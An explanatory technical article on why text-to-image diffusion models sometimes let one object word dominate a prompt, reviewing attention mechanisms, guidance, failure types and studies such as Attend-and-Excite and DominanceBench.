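# Keyword dominance in text-to-image models: why one object word can override the rest of a prompt

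## How a prompt steers an image model, and what it means for one word to dominate

*MMPlanner* (Tabassum, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a picture of butter when given a recipe step about adding butter and mixing until crumbly.

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Such models can produce images that pass for photographs, yet they sometimes draw one thing from the prompt and leave out the rest. For example, they may omit a second object or show a process with several stages as one still picture. We might naturally describe this as one keyword dominating the prompt, but to judge whether that explains the failure, we need to know how the model uses the words.

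### From words to a picture

Given the prompt "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", an example from *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023), the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stable Diffusion models accept at most 77 tokens, so *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had to keep its long descriptions of cartoon characters within that limit.

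A network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that the image model can use. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder has 123 million parameters, while the network that makes the image has about 860 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Information passes between words during encoding, so the vector for "cat" already contains some information about "blue".

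The picture itself starts as random noise. A diffusion model learns its trade from spoiled images: the training program adds noise to a real picture, and the network has to predict what was added, given the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, write the training loss as

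$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction, $z_t$ the noisy picture at step $t$, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ the encoded caption. The loss measures error in the predicted noise and has no term for whether the image depicts each noun in the caption.

The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise, predicting the noise in it, removing a portion, and repeating. Chefer and colleagues use 50 of these denoising steps. A number called the seed sets the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture. Stable Diffusion saves computation by doing all this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

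Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, examined the model's successive predictions of the finished image and found that the early steps settle the layout while the later ones refine detail. They also found that mismatches between prompt and picture often come from a flawed initial layout. Chefer and colleagues stop correcting the image halfway through the 50 steps because the final steps no longer move objects around. A cat missing from the layout by then is unlikely to appear.

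### Cross-attention, where words compete

The denoising network in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the step number and the prompt enter this network by separate routes. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers at several resolutions of the forming image.

Each such layer treats the image as a grid of patches. From every patch it computes a vector called a query, and from every token two vectors, a key and a value. The operation is

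$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values. The product $QK^T$ holds one score for each pair of patch and token, high when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, with $d$ the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for one patch are positive and add up to 1. The patch then takes in the value vectors in those proportions.

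Suppose one patch has a score of 4 for "bowl" and 2 for "cat" after the division, ignoring the other tokens. Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the weights are $54.6/62.0 = 0.88$ for "bowl" and 0.12 for "cat". If the score for "bowl" rises to 5, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. "Cat" loses more than half of its influence on the patch, even though its own score hasn't changed, because the weights within a patch always sum to 1.

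Tokens compete separately in each patch, however, so "bowl" can have the higher weight in one patch and "cat" in another. A good picture of a bowl and a cat needs both kinds of patch. Problems start when "cat" has a high weight in no patch. Chefer and colleagues point out that every patch can draw on every token, but no mechanism ensures that at least one patch attends to each token. A token's early lead may also grow, because the queries at each step are computed from the image produced by the previous step.

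Real attention maps are more complicated than the two-token case. CLIP puts a marker before the first word, and in Stable Diffusion that marker consistently receives a lot of attention, so Chefer and colleagues discard it and rescale the remaining weights before comparing words. A high weight also doesn't guarantee that an object will appear. If only a single patch attends strongly to an animal's token, the result may be just a fragment, such as a silhouette that resembles a body part. Attention weights are evidence about how an image was produced, but someone still has to look at the image to know whether it contains the requested object.

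### Joint attention and autoregressive generation

In cross-attention, information flows only from text to image, so the token vectors don't change after encoding. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, replaced this in Stable Diffusion 3 with what is now usually called joint attention. Text tokens and image patches keep separate weight matrices but form one sequence in which every element attends to every other, so the image can also change the text vectors. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, conclude that a word's vector can therefore come to hold information about the state of the picture, including whether the thing it names is forming. Most leading models now use this design, according to *TIDE* (2026); FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are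 two examples.

One softmax now covers both words and patches, and the patches far outnumber the words. For a FLUX.1 image 1,024 pixels square, Lv and colleagues count 4,096 image tokens against 512 text tokens. If all scores were equal, the text would get a ninth of each patch's attention, compared with all of it in cross-attention. They argue that this dilution weakens the prompt's influence on the image. Dilution alone cannot explain why one word dominates another, because the added patches shrink every word's weight by the same factor. If 16 image patches with a score of 2 each are added to the bowl-and-cat example, the two words' weights fall from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.30 and 0.04, but the ratio stays at about 7.4 to 1. An already weak word might still drop below the level it needs to produce an object.

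Autoregressive image models work differently. A tokenizer first converts training pictures into sequences of discrete codes, called image tokens, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) learns to predict each code from what precedes it. *SJD++* (2025) describes generation as starting with the prompt's text tokens and a marker for the start of the image. The model then samples image tokens one at a time, adding each to the context for the next, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Randomness comes from sampling each token, and there is no noisy image to clean up. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. A single system could also combine the two approaches. One of OpenAI's published sample images illustrates this with a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through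 a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, though it is weak evidence for how the product works.

### Turning up the prompt

Diffusion models commonly have a further control, a dial for how strongly the prompt as a whole pulls on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the label for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. (A share of 10 or 20 percent worked about equally well in their tests, and 50 percent worked worse.) At generation time the network runs twice per step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

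$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z, c) = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(z, c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $c$ is the condition (the prompt) and $w$ is the guidance strength. The formula is easier to read as $\epsilon(z,c) + w\,[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z)]$, which takes the prediction with the prompt and exaggerates its difference from the prediction without it. If the two predictions for some value in the latent are 0.5 and 0.3, then $w = 3$ gives $0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.1$. The tutorial *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) uses a single scale $\gamma$, which equals $1 + w$. At $\gamma = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and above 1 the model moves away from what it would have drawn without the prompt.

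A higher guidance scale gives images that fit the condition better and resemble each other more. Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, using class labels instead of sentences as the condition. Going from no guidance to $w = 4$ raised the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images with confidence, from about 82 to 421. The FID measures the distance between the generated set and real photographs, so lower is better, and it also rises when variety falls. It improved from 7.3 with no guidance to 2.4 at $w = 0.3$, then worsened to 21.5 at $w = 4$.

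Raising the guidance scale $w$ may not restore a word missing from the picture, because it amplifies the effect of the whole prompt, not of individual words. If the prediction for "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" differs from the unprompted one mainly in bowl-like ways, a larger $w$ mostly strengthens the bowl-like features. Chefer and colleagues note that even with guidance, users often have to reword a prompt extensively to get what they asked for.

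### Kinds of failure

*Concept neglect* occurs when something the prompt names is missing from the image, and a single image is enough to establish it. For example, a prompt asks for a yellow bowl and a blue cat, but only the bowl appears. Chefer and colleagues call this "catastrophic neglect" and apply the term to missing subjects. Baek and colleagues call it "concept omission" and also include ignored attributes, such as shape or texture.

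Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, use *dominance* only for prompts where one concept appears consistently across random seeds while the other rarely does. Their standard case is "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", which yields the Bavarian castle seed after seed but hardly ever a coaster. One image isn't enough to show dominance because the starting noise could explain a missing coaster, but a long run of images without one suggests that something about the two concepts is responsible.

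Sometimes the model replaces a requested object with another. A request for "a tea cup of iced coke" usually produces iced coke in a glass, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, attribute this to training images in which the drink and the glass appear together. They distinguish this *replacement by a learned association* from ordinary interference between two named concepts because the prompt doesn't mention a glass.

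The prompt "videogame, plumber" produces Nintendo's Mario, even though it doesn't include his name. He et al. use the term *indirect anchoring* for cases where a few generic keywords produce a specific known character. The image can still match the whole prompt, since Mario is a plumber from a video game. The problem is that a general request produced one particular character.

*Dropped progression* concerns prompts that ask for an ordered series of states. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* (Wu and Huang, 2026) has models draw a single image with four panels showing the initial state, the onset of an action, the transition and the final state. It lists missing intermediate states and premature final states among the recurring failures. A glass of milk that is full before anyone tips the bottle would be a premature final state. When the output is one picture with no panels, the model can draw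 a single object in place of the whole process, as in the butter image.

Keyword dominance is easy to confuse with attribute binding errors, in which the right objects appear with the wrong properties. For example, a prompt for a blue cat and a yellow bowl might produce a yellow cat and a blue bowl, with neither object displacing the other. The two problems are related, though, because the text encoder's vector for "cat" already contains some information about "blue". Chefer and colleagues therefore expect that restoring a neglected cat will often restore its color too.

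Memorization means that the model reproduces a particular training image almost exactly. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures for each, and found 109 near-copies. They did not count a new, recognizable picture of Barack Obama as memorized, because it is not close enough to any single training photograph. Most pictures of Mario in a new pose would not count either, even though the character plainly came from the training data. Dominance is different from memorization because it concerns what happens when a prompt combines two concepts. The castle can look different in every picture and still crowd out the coaster.

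"Keyword dominance" means that the usual picture for one word fills the image, and little or nothing from the rest of the prompt appears. The term describes this outcome, not a single established cause. Jeong and Lee blame training images of one concept that all look alike. Zhao and colleagues point to habitual pairings, and Tabassum and colleagues attribute the butter to information that the recipe step leaves implicit. More than one of these causes could affect the same prompt, and the finished image isn't enough to tell them apart. To do that, an experimenter has to change one suspected cause and hold the others as steady as possible, as Jeong and Lee did when they trained copies of Stable Diffusion on sets of castle photographs that ranged from nearly identical to fairly varied.

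## A cat and a frog: when the second object is missing

Chefer and colleagues give an example in which Stable Diffusion, prompted for a cat and a frog, drew only the cat. The attention map for "cat" highlighted the cat, while the map for "frog" highlighted unrelated areas. They attributed this failure, known as catastrophic neglect, to weak attention to the missing word, and in 2023 they built Attend-and-Excite to strengthen that attention as the image is generated. They designed it for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which newer models have long since surpassed, but most later work on missing objects refines or disputes their explanation.

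### Raising attention to the neglected word

Attend-and-Excite works with attention maps of 16 by 16 patches. It averages them over all the attention heads at that resolution (a head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs side by side). The user, or a program that finds nouns, chooses the subject tokens, here "cat" and "frog". At denoising step $t$, the method takes the highest value in the map $A_t^s$ of each subject token $s$ and computes the loss

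$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max A_t^s\right)$$

The outer maximum selects the subject with the weakest peak. If the peak for "cat" is 0.6 and the peak for "frog" is 0.1, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.9 and depends only on the peak for "frog".

The program then adjusts the noisy image and leaves the network's weights alone:

$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}$$

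The gradient $\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$ gives, for each number in the latent, the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Subtracting it moves the latent toward one in which some patch attends more to "frog". The step size $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 20 to 10 over the run. The network then performs its ordinary denoising step.

One adjustment per step was often too little. Chefer and colleagues argued that an object whose attention stays low in the early steps will not appear, so they set minimum peaks of 0.05 at step 0, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. At these three steps, the program repeats the adjustment until every subject token reaches the minimum or it has made 20 attempts. A frog with a peak of 0.1 would pass at step 0, but at step 10 the program would keep adjusting to raise it to 0.5. The minimum rises in stages because too many adjustments at once can push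 the latent away from anything the network was trained on, which makes the picture incoherent.

The test set had 276 prompts, each naming two animals, an animal and a colored object, or two colored objects, with 64 images per prompt. CLIP can give an image of a lone cat a high score for "a cat and a dog", so Chefer and colleagues scored each image against each object separately and kept the lower score. Attend-and-Excite raised this score by at least 7 percent over plain Stable Diffusion. Chefer and colleagues also asked 65 people which of four methods produced the image that best matched the prompt. For pairs of animals, 90.7 percent of the answers favored Attend-and-Excite and 2.3 percent favored plain Stable Diffusion.

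The Attend-and-Excite paper also tests multiplying a word's existing attention map by a constant, a simpler fix taken from the image-editing method Prompt-to-Prompt. The missing object often stayed missing. According to the paper, a neglected word has no region of its own, so multiplying its map amplifies attention where the object isn't forming. Attend-and-Excite changes the latent itself, so it can move the attention elsewhere.

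### How much harder is a second object?

In *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed as prompts named more objects. They took 80 object descriptions from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, used the language model GPT-3.5 to combine them into sentences with two or three objects, and judged the resulting images by hand. The error rate was 2.5 percent with one object, 50.4 percent with two and 86.0 percent with three. Neglect made up 93.4 percent of the two-object errors and 94.0 percent of the three-object errors. In the remaining errors, the features of several objects had merged into one.

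If each object failed independently 2.5 percent of the time, at least one would be missing in about 5 percent of pairs ($1 - 0.975^2 = 0.049$) and 7 percent of groups of three. The observed error rates are more than ten times as high. The single-object figure comes from only 80 descriptions and could easily be off, but even a true rate of 10 percent would give error rates of just 19 and 27 percent. The objects must be interfering with each other. Without interference, each object would have to fail about 30 percent of the time in a pair and 48 percent in a group of three to produce the observed rates.

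Some of the increase might come from the interactions and adverbs that GPT-3.5 added to the sentences, which the single-object prompts lacked. But simple prompts without these additions often fail too. *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade et al., 2024) used 1,275 prompts, all of the form "a bird and a cup". Its VLM judge, a vision-language model that scores an image by answering questions about it, found both objects in only 40.0 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

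Chang and colleagues then looked for wording that would bring the missing object back. They asked for a "hollow-centered" donut when a donut disappeared beside a two-wheeled bicycle, and for an eagle when a bird disappeared beside a giraffe. Adding visible features cut the error rate by 26.9 percent, and using more specific nouns cut it by 24.6 percent. The gap in total attention between the objects shrank in 80.9 percent of the images that the new wording repaired, but also in 29.0 percent of those that were still wrong. More even attention is clearly associated with success, but it is less clear that evenness causes the repairs, because about a fifth of them happened without it and because "eagle" changes the text vector as well as the attention map.

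### Two words in the same place

Attend-and-Excite asks how strongly each word's map peaks. It doesn't ask whether two words peak in the same patch. Marioriyad and colleagues compared three possible causes of a missing object: too little attention to its word, attention spread too thinly over the picture, and overlap between the maps of different words. They generated images for 190 prompts that paired 20 objects and checked how well each measure tracked success. All three did to some degree, but overlap tracked it best. One of their overlap measures is

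$$\mathrm{IoU} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{P_1[i,j]\,P_2[i,j]}{P_1[i,j] + P_2[i,j]}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two words' maps, each rescaled to add up to 1 over the whole picture. The result is 0 if the words never share a patch and 0.5 if their maps are identical. Because of the rescaling, two very faint maps in different corners still score 0, so the measure captures something that Attend-and-Excite's loss does not.

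They next used several overlap measures as losses, adjusting the latent in the same way as Attend-and-Excite. The most successful loss pushed the centers of the two attention maps apart. Human raters marked each object as fully drawn, partly drawn or missing, and Marioriyad and colleagues report two averages, one that counts a partly drawn object as half and one that counts it as zero. Together the averages imply these shares for two-object prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

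| Method | Fully drawn | Partly drawn | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.7% | 5.6% | 39.7% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 57.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Pushing map centers apart | 70.2% | 21.2% | 8.6% |

Attend-and-Excite halved the share of missing objects, but most of the objects it recovered were only partly drawn. Chefer and colleagues had seen this problem while developing the method. When they prompted an early version for a rabbit with a crown, it didn't draw a complete crown, but attention to "crown" was very high on a small spot of the rabbit's head. They then blurred the attention maps so that a single patch could no longer satisfy the loss. Judging by the table, the blur only partly solved the problem.

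Adding a term for attention strength to the center-distance loss raised the share of images in which the VLM judge found both objects only slightly, from 88.2 to 89.8 percent. Marioriyad and colleagues take this as a sign that overlap is the root cause and weak attention a minor one. But the two causes are hard to separate because the weights within a patch add up to 1. When one word's weight in a patch falls, the other word's weight there can rise even without a term that rewards it. Marioriyad and colleagues also acknowledge that CLIP's text encoder represents complex prompts poorly and that they did not examine it as a cause. If the encoder gives two words vectors that draw attention to the same patches, the encoder would be the source of the failure and overlap an intermediate step.

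Newer base models also left out objects less often, even without correction. Stable Diffusion XL on its own included both objects in 76.2 percent of images, nearly the same as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Attend-and-Excite (76.5 percent). Pushing the map centers apart raised Stable Diffusion XL's rate to 90.4 percent.

However, separate attention maps don't guarantee separate objects. *CoCoNO* (Sundaram, Pal and colleagues, 2024) also examines self-attention, through which patches of the image take information from each other. Patches with similar self-attention form a segment, and a segment tends to become one object. For a prompt with a cow and a buffalo, the attention maps for the two words covered different areas of the same segment, and the image contained one animal. The problem was already visible after one denoising step. In another case, "cat" and "dog" both had strong maps and the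 image had two segments, but the map for "dog" covered both segments, and the image contained two dogs.

Sundaram and colleagues therefore match each segment to one word. One part of their loss requires every word to have a segment of its own, and another penalizes attention that falls in a segment belonging to a different word. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the first part raised an automatic score for how well the image matches the prompt from 0.60 to 0.71, and both parts together raised it to 0.76. Their evidence that an animal goes missing because two animals share a segment comes from example images, and they don't count how many missing objects fit this explanation.

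### The starting noise and the order of the words

CoCoNO corrects the starting noise before the main denoising run begins. It adjusts the noise's mean and spread, tries the result with a single denoising step, computes the loss and repeats. A penalty keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. An earlier method, InitNO, searches for good noise in a similar way. *Steer Away From Mode Collisions* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. On prompts with two animals, InitNO scored 1.01, against 0.82 for Attend-and-Excite and −0.27 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5.

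Dutta and colleagues also tested the influence of the start of generation more directly. In Stable Diffusion XL, they replaced the noisy image during only the first three of 50 steps, using a combination of the network's predictions for the full prompt and for each object. The ImageReward score for prompts with two animals rose from 0.78 to 1.09. It also rose for prompts with two colored objects, but their score from a VLM judge fell from 0.49 to 0.45.

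Word order, unlike the noise, stays the same from seed to seed. Tunanyan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Concept T2I-Zero*, observed that the first object named in a prompt often suppresses the second. When they swapped the vectors for "cat" and "dog" before the text encoder, which amounts to writing the words in the other order, it changed which animal dominated the image. Swapping the vectors after the encoder made no difference.

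The second result follows from the attention formula. Each patch takes a weighted sum over the tokens, and the order of the terms does not change a sum, so Stable Diffusion's image network has no direct access to word order. Any effect of order must come from the text encoder, but the experiment does not show what the encoder does to favor the first word.

Tunanyan and colleagues suggest that vector length determines which word dominates, since the dominant word's vector is often longer. Length does affect attention. In the earlier example, "bowl" had a score of 4 and "cat" had 2. Shortening the vector for "bowl" by a quarter would lower its score to 3 and its weight in the patch from 0.88 to 0.73. The patch would also receive weaker information from "bowl", because the value vector shrinks too. Tunanyan and colleagues tried shortening the dominant word's vector and compared the results with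 other remedies, using sample images for "A photo of a cat and a dog". One prompt is weak evidence that vector length explains missing objects in general.

### Drift toward a picture of one thing

Dutta and colleagues look for the cause in what the model learned about whole pictures. Some training photographs of cats also contain a dog that is half hidden or barely noticeable. The researchers suggest that the model comes to treat such a picture as a likely result for "a cat and a dog", partly because it saw relatively few captions with several objects. Denoising can then drift toward what is essentially a cat picture. They call the high-probability regions where this happens "problematic modes".

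Their remedy is to favor pictures that are likely under the full prompt but unlikely under each single concept. For a cat and a dog, the new probability $q(x)$ of a picture $x$ is proportional to a ratio:

$$q(x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{cat and dog})}{p(x \mid \text{cat})\;p(x \mid \text{dog})}$$

Suppose that, under the full prompt, a lopsided picture with a large cat and a faint dog is twice as likely as a balanced picture of both. Under "cat" alone, the lopsided picture is ten times as likely as the balanced one, and under "dog" alone, the two are equally likely. After the division, the balanced picture is five times as likely as the lopsided one.

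In practice, the network predicts the noise for the full prompt and again for each concept by itself. After the three steps of resampling, the method gives the full prompt a weight of 2 and the single concepts negative weights that add up to −1. For two concepts at equal distance from the current prediction, the combination is

$$2\,\epsilon_{\text{cat and dog}} - 0.5\,\epsilon_{\text{cat}} - 0.5\,\epsilon_{\text{dog}}$$

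If the prediction for the full prompt lies closer to the one for "cat", "cat" gets the larger negative weight. The correction stops after the first 10 of 50 steps.

Eleven people rated the results, and their average score for two-animal prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.53 with plain Stable Diffusion XL to 0.88 with the method. The method also raised the ImageReward score for two animals on PixArt-Σ, another diffusion model, from 1.07 to 1.38. Composable Diffusion, an older method, does roughly the reverse by adding the predictions for the single concepts together. On PixArt-Σ, it lowered the VLM judge's score for two animals from 0.69 to 0.21. This fits the idea that a pull toward single-concept pictures does harm, although Dutta and colleagues also blame the weights Composable Diffusion uses.

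They write that the gains validate their hypothesis, which is too strong a claim. A more direct test would check whether, in the early steps, runs that lose the dog are closer to the cat-only prediction than runs that keep the dog. Their program already computes this distance at each corrected step, but they use it only to set the weights.

### Is weak attention the cause?

The attention a word receives does not reliably predict whether its object appears. For a prompt with a wolf and a bear, Sundaram and colleagues show an image that lacks one of the animals, although both words had strong attention maps. Tunanyan and colleagues show a pot that appeared although attention to "pot" was very low. The empty tokens that fill the unused places after the prompt had picked up information about the pot during encoding and passed it on to the image. Low attention to a word may therefore make an omission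 more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

Omitting an object can also cause low attention to its word. Each patch's query is computed from the forming image, so once the layout contains only a cat, no patch may match "frog" well. The misplaced frog map in the finished image is therefore weak evidence that low attention caused the omission. Differences in the first few steps are stronger evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues compare two runs that started with different levels of attention to "bird", and the bird was lost in the run that started lower. The cow and the buffalo already shared a segment after one step. Even so, the noise or the text encoder may have caused both the early attention pattern and the omission.

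The success of Attend-and-Excite doesn't show that weak attention caused the frog to go missing, because the method's update changes the whole latent, and any change that makes room for a frog is likely to raise attention to "frog" as well. Dutta and colleagues improve the results without using the attention maps, and Chang and colleagues bring objects back by changing a noun. Remedies aimed at weak attention, unlucky noise, vague nouns and drift toward a single concept all help with the same failure, so a remedy's success doesn't prove that its target was the original cause. The maps are also harder to interpret in newer transformers with joint attention, where the image can alter the word vectors as it forms.

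Stronger evidence would come from lowering the attention to one word in a run that would otherwise draw both objects. Park, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, did something close to this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. They reversed and doubled the attention to all the content words of a prompt, one head after another. An object's copper look was gone after 11 heads when they began with those most relevant to materials, but they had to alter 71 when they began with the least relevant. Animals and geometric patterns showed the same contrast.

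The experiment shows that a concept needs attention to appear in the picture, and that it depends on some heads much more than others. Attend-and-Excite averages over heads, so it can miss a weakness in the few that matter most for an object. When Park and colleagues added head-by-head rescaling to Attend-and-Excite, results improved by a further 2.3 to 6.3 percent. But in the experiment they suppressed all the content words at once, and far more severely than ordinary competition between words would, so it remains unclear whether the frog went missing for lack of attention.

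## Neuschwanstein Castle coaster: when a landmark suppresses an everyday object

Most explanations for the missing frog involve the starting noise, the attention each word gets, or the patches two words share, all within a single run. Jeong and Lee instead look at the photographs the model learned from. For the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", they show five pictures each from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both the castle and a coaster appear in one of the pictures from 1.4 and two of those from 2.1.

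### Scoring a picture for dominance

To measure dominance, Jeong and Lee have a VLM judge, Qwen2.5-VL, answer five yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. For the coaster, the judge has to say whether one is visible, whether the image focuses on one, whether the shape is recognizable as one, and so on. Let $C_1$ be the number of yes answers for the dominant concept, $C_2$ the number for the other concept, and $N$ the number of questions per concept. The DvD Score (short for "dominant vs. dominated") is

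$$\text{DvD Score} = \frac{C_1\,(N - C_2)}{N^2} \times 100$$

The product is large only if the judge sees the castle and doesn't see the coaster. With $N = 5$, some possible scores are:

| Yes answers for castle | Yes answers for coaster | DvD Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jeong and Lee count a picture as a case of dominance if at least three castle answers and at most two coaster answers are yes. The lowest score that satisfies this rule is 36, so they use 36 as the threshold. Only two combinations reach the threshold but break the rule, and both score 40. The first has five yes answers for the castle and three for the coaster, so most of the coaster answers are yes. The second has two for the castle and none for the coaster, so most of the castle answers are no.

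The five questions are also less independent than the formula suggests. Whether a coaster is "visible", "included or partly shown" or "recognizable" is nearly the same question, so a judge that overlooks the coaster in one answer will probably overlook it in all five.

### Three hundred prompts that fail

Jeong and Lee built their benchmark, DominanceBench, from captions in LAION, the collection of web images that Stable Diffusion was trained on. They looked for captions 20 to 50 characters long that contained one famous name and one everyday object. The names came from lists of artists (Van Gogh, Hokusai), fictional characters (Batman, Hello Kitty) and landmarks (the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower). The objects are mostly things that shops print pictures on, such as mugs, tote bags and mouse pads, though the list also includes "Halloween". They generated ten images for each caption with Stable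 Diffusion 1.4 and kept the caption if at least seven images passed the threshold. This left 300 prompts, 100 for each type of name.

A prompt had to fail on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to get into the benchmark, so that model's failure rate on it is uninformative. In Stable Diffusion XL, 85.33 percent of the prompts were still above the threshold, as were 67.33 percent in PixArt, which uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. Dominance is therefore not limited to one network, at least for prompts that already failed on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

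Jeong and Lee also tested a set of prompts that they had not filtered for failure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92.67 percent of these were above the threshold, which means that the filter had little to remove. Nearly every prompt of this kind failed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 the share was 50.67 percent, so the problem shrank a good deal between two versions of the same system. (The figures for Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt come from the filtered set, so the four percentages don't form a ranking.)

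A bigger concern is that "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" is a different kind of request from "a cat and a frog". It has no "and" or "on" and reads like the title of a product listing. The natural interpretation is a coaster with a picture of the castle printed on it, so the model has to draw the castle as decoration on the coaster rather than fit two animals side by side.

The training data may also explain the missing coaster. Sellers of printed goods often show the printed picture up close. If many of the images with such captions show a castle filling the frame, the model has learned to match those captions with castles, and the missing coaster is a labeling problem. Looking through the training images attached to the 300 captions would show how often this happens. Prompts written as full sentences, such as "a coaster on a table in front of Neuschwanstein Castle", would test whether the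 model still leaves out the coaster when the wording clearly asks for both objects.

The models are also old. Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023, and there appears to be no published run of DominanceBench on FLUX.1, Qwen-Image or anything later. Newer models still leave out requested concepts. On ConceptMix, a benchmark whose prompts combine several visual concepts, *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that FLUX.1-dev satisfied the whole prompt 41 percent of the time at the second of seven difficulty levels, and Qwen-Image 66 percent. But those prompts don't pair a landmark with a household object, so the results don't show whether the castle would still suppress the coaster.

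### Are the castle photographs too much alike?

Photographs of Neuschwanstein Castle in LAION show the same white facade and pointed towers and much the same mountains, whereas coasters are round or square, plain or patterned, and made of many materials. Jeong and Lee propose that a model trained on such data learns a rigid representation of the castle and a flexible one of the coaster, and that the rigid one dominates when a prompt combines them.

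To check that their famous names have more uniform pictures, they collected up to 1,000 training images for each term and converted each image to a vector with CLIP. They then measured the cosine distance between images of the same category. This distance is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge, so a category of near-identical pictures has a low median distance.

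| Category | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Landmarks | 0.3079 |
| Characters | 0.4417 |
| Artists | 0.4660 |
| Everyday objects | 0.4672 |

Landmarks fit the theory well, and characters fit it to some degree. Artists hardly fit it, because their images are almost exactly as varied as those of the objects they're supposed to dominate. A hundred of the 300 prompts in DominanceBench pair an artist with an object, and all of them passed the filter, so a third of the benchmark shows strong dominance without much of the difference in variety that is supposed to cause it.

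Uniformity might still explain the results for artists, because CLIP may be more sensitive to subject than to style. Van Gogh's sunflowers and night skies, for example, have different subjects but similar brushwork. The distances would then understate how uniform an artist's pictures are in style, which is what matters here. A measure designed for style could settle this. Until someone applies one, uniformity is a good explanation for landmarks but a doubtful one for artists.

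### One word, five sets of photographs

Landmarks differ from mugs in more than the uniformity of their photographs. For example, landmarks have proper names, are large, and are photographed outdoors. Comparing the two categories therefore can't isolate the effect of uniformity, so Jeong and Lee ran an experiment in which they changed only how varied the photographs were.

They used DreamBooth, a method for teaching an existing image model a new subject from a small set of pictures. The user pairs the pictures with an identifier, a word that stands for the subject, and continues training until the model links the two. *DreamBooth* (2022) explains that an ordinary English word is a poor identifier because the model would first have to unlearn its existing meaning. A random string of letters can also fail because the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which have strong associations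 of their own in the model. The method therefore uses a rare token from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Jeong and Lee used the word "sks", a popular choice that already has some associations. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) avoids such identifiers because "sks" "conveys undesirable semantics" (SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle). This is a minor problem here because every copy of the model started with the same associations for "sks", so they can't explain differences between the copies.

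Jeong and Lee trained models on five sets of 120 castle photographs each, ranging from nearly identical pictures to varied ones. They tested the models on 100 prompts that combined the new word with other concepts, using both word orders because the first word can have an advantage. Dominance rose as the photographs became less varied, and the difference was statistically significant in five of six comparisons.

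This is the best evidence in the paper. Every set had the same number of photographs, so the castle didn't dominate merely because the model had seen more of it. The test also showed that changing the data changed the pictures, while the studies of attention maps mostly could not show cause and effect.

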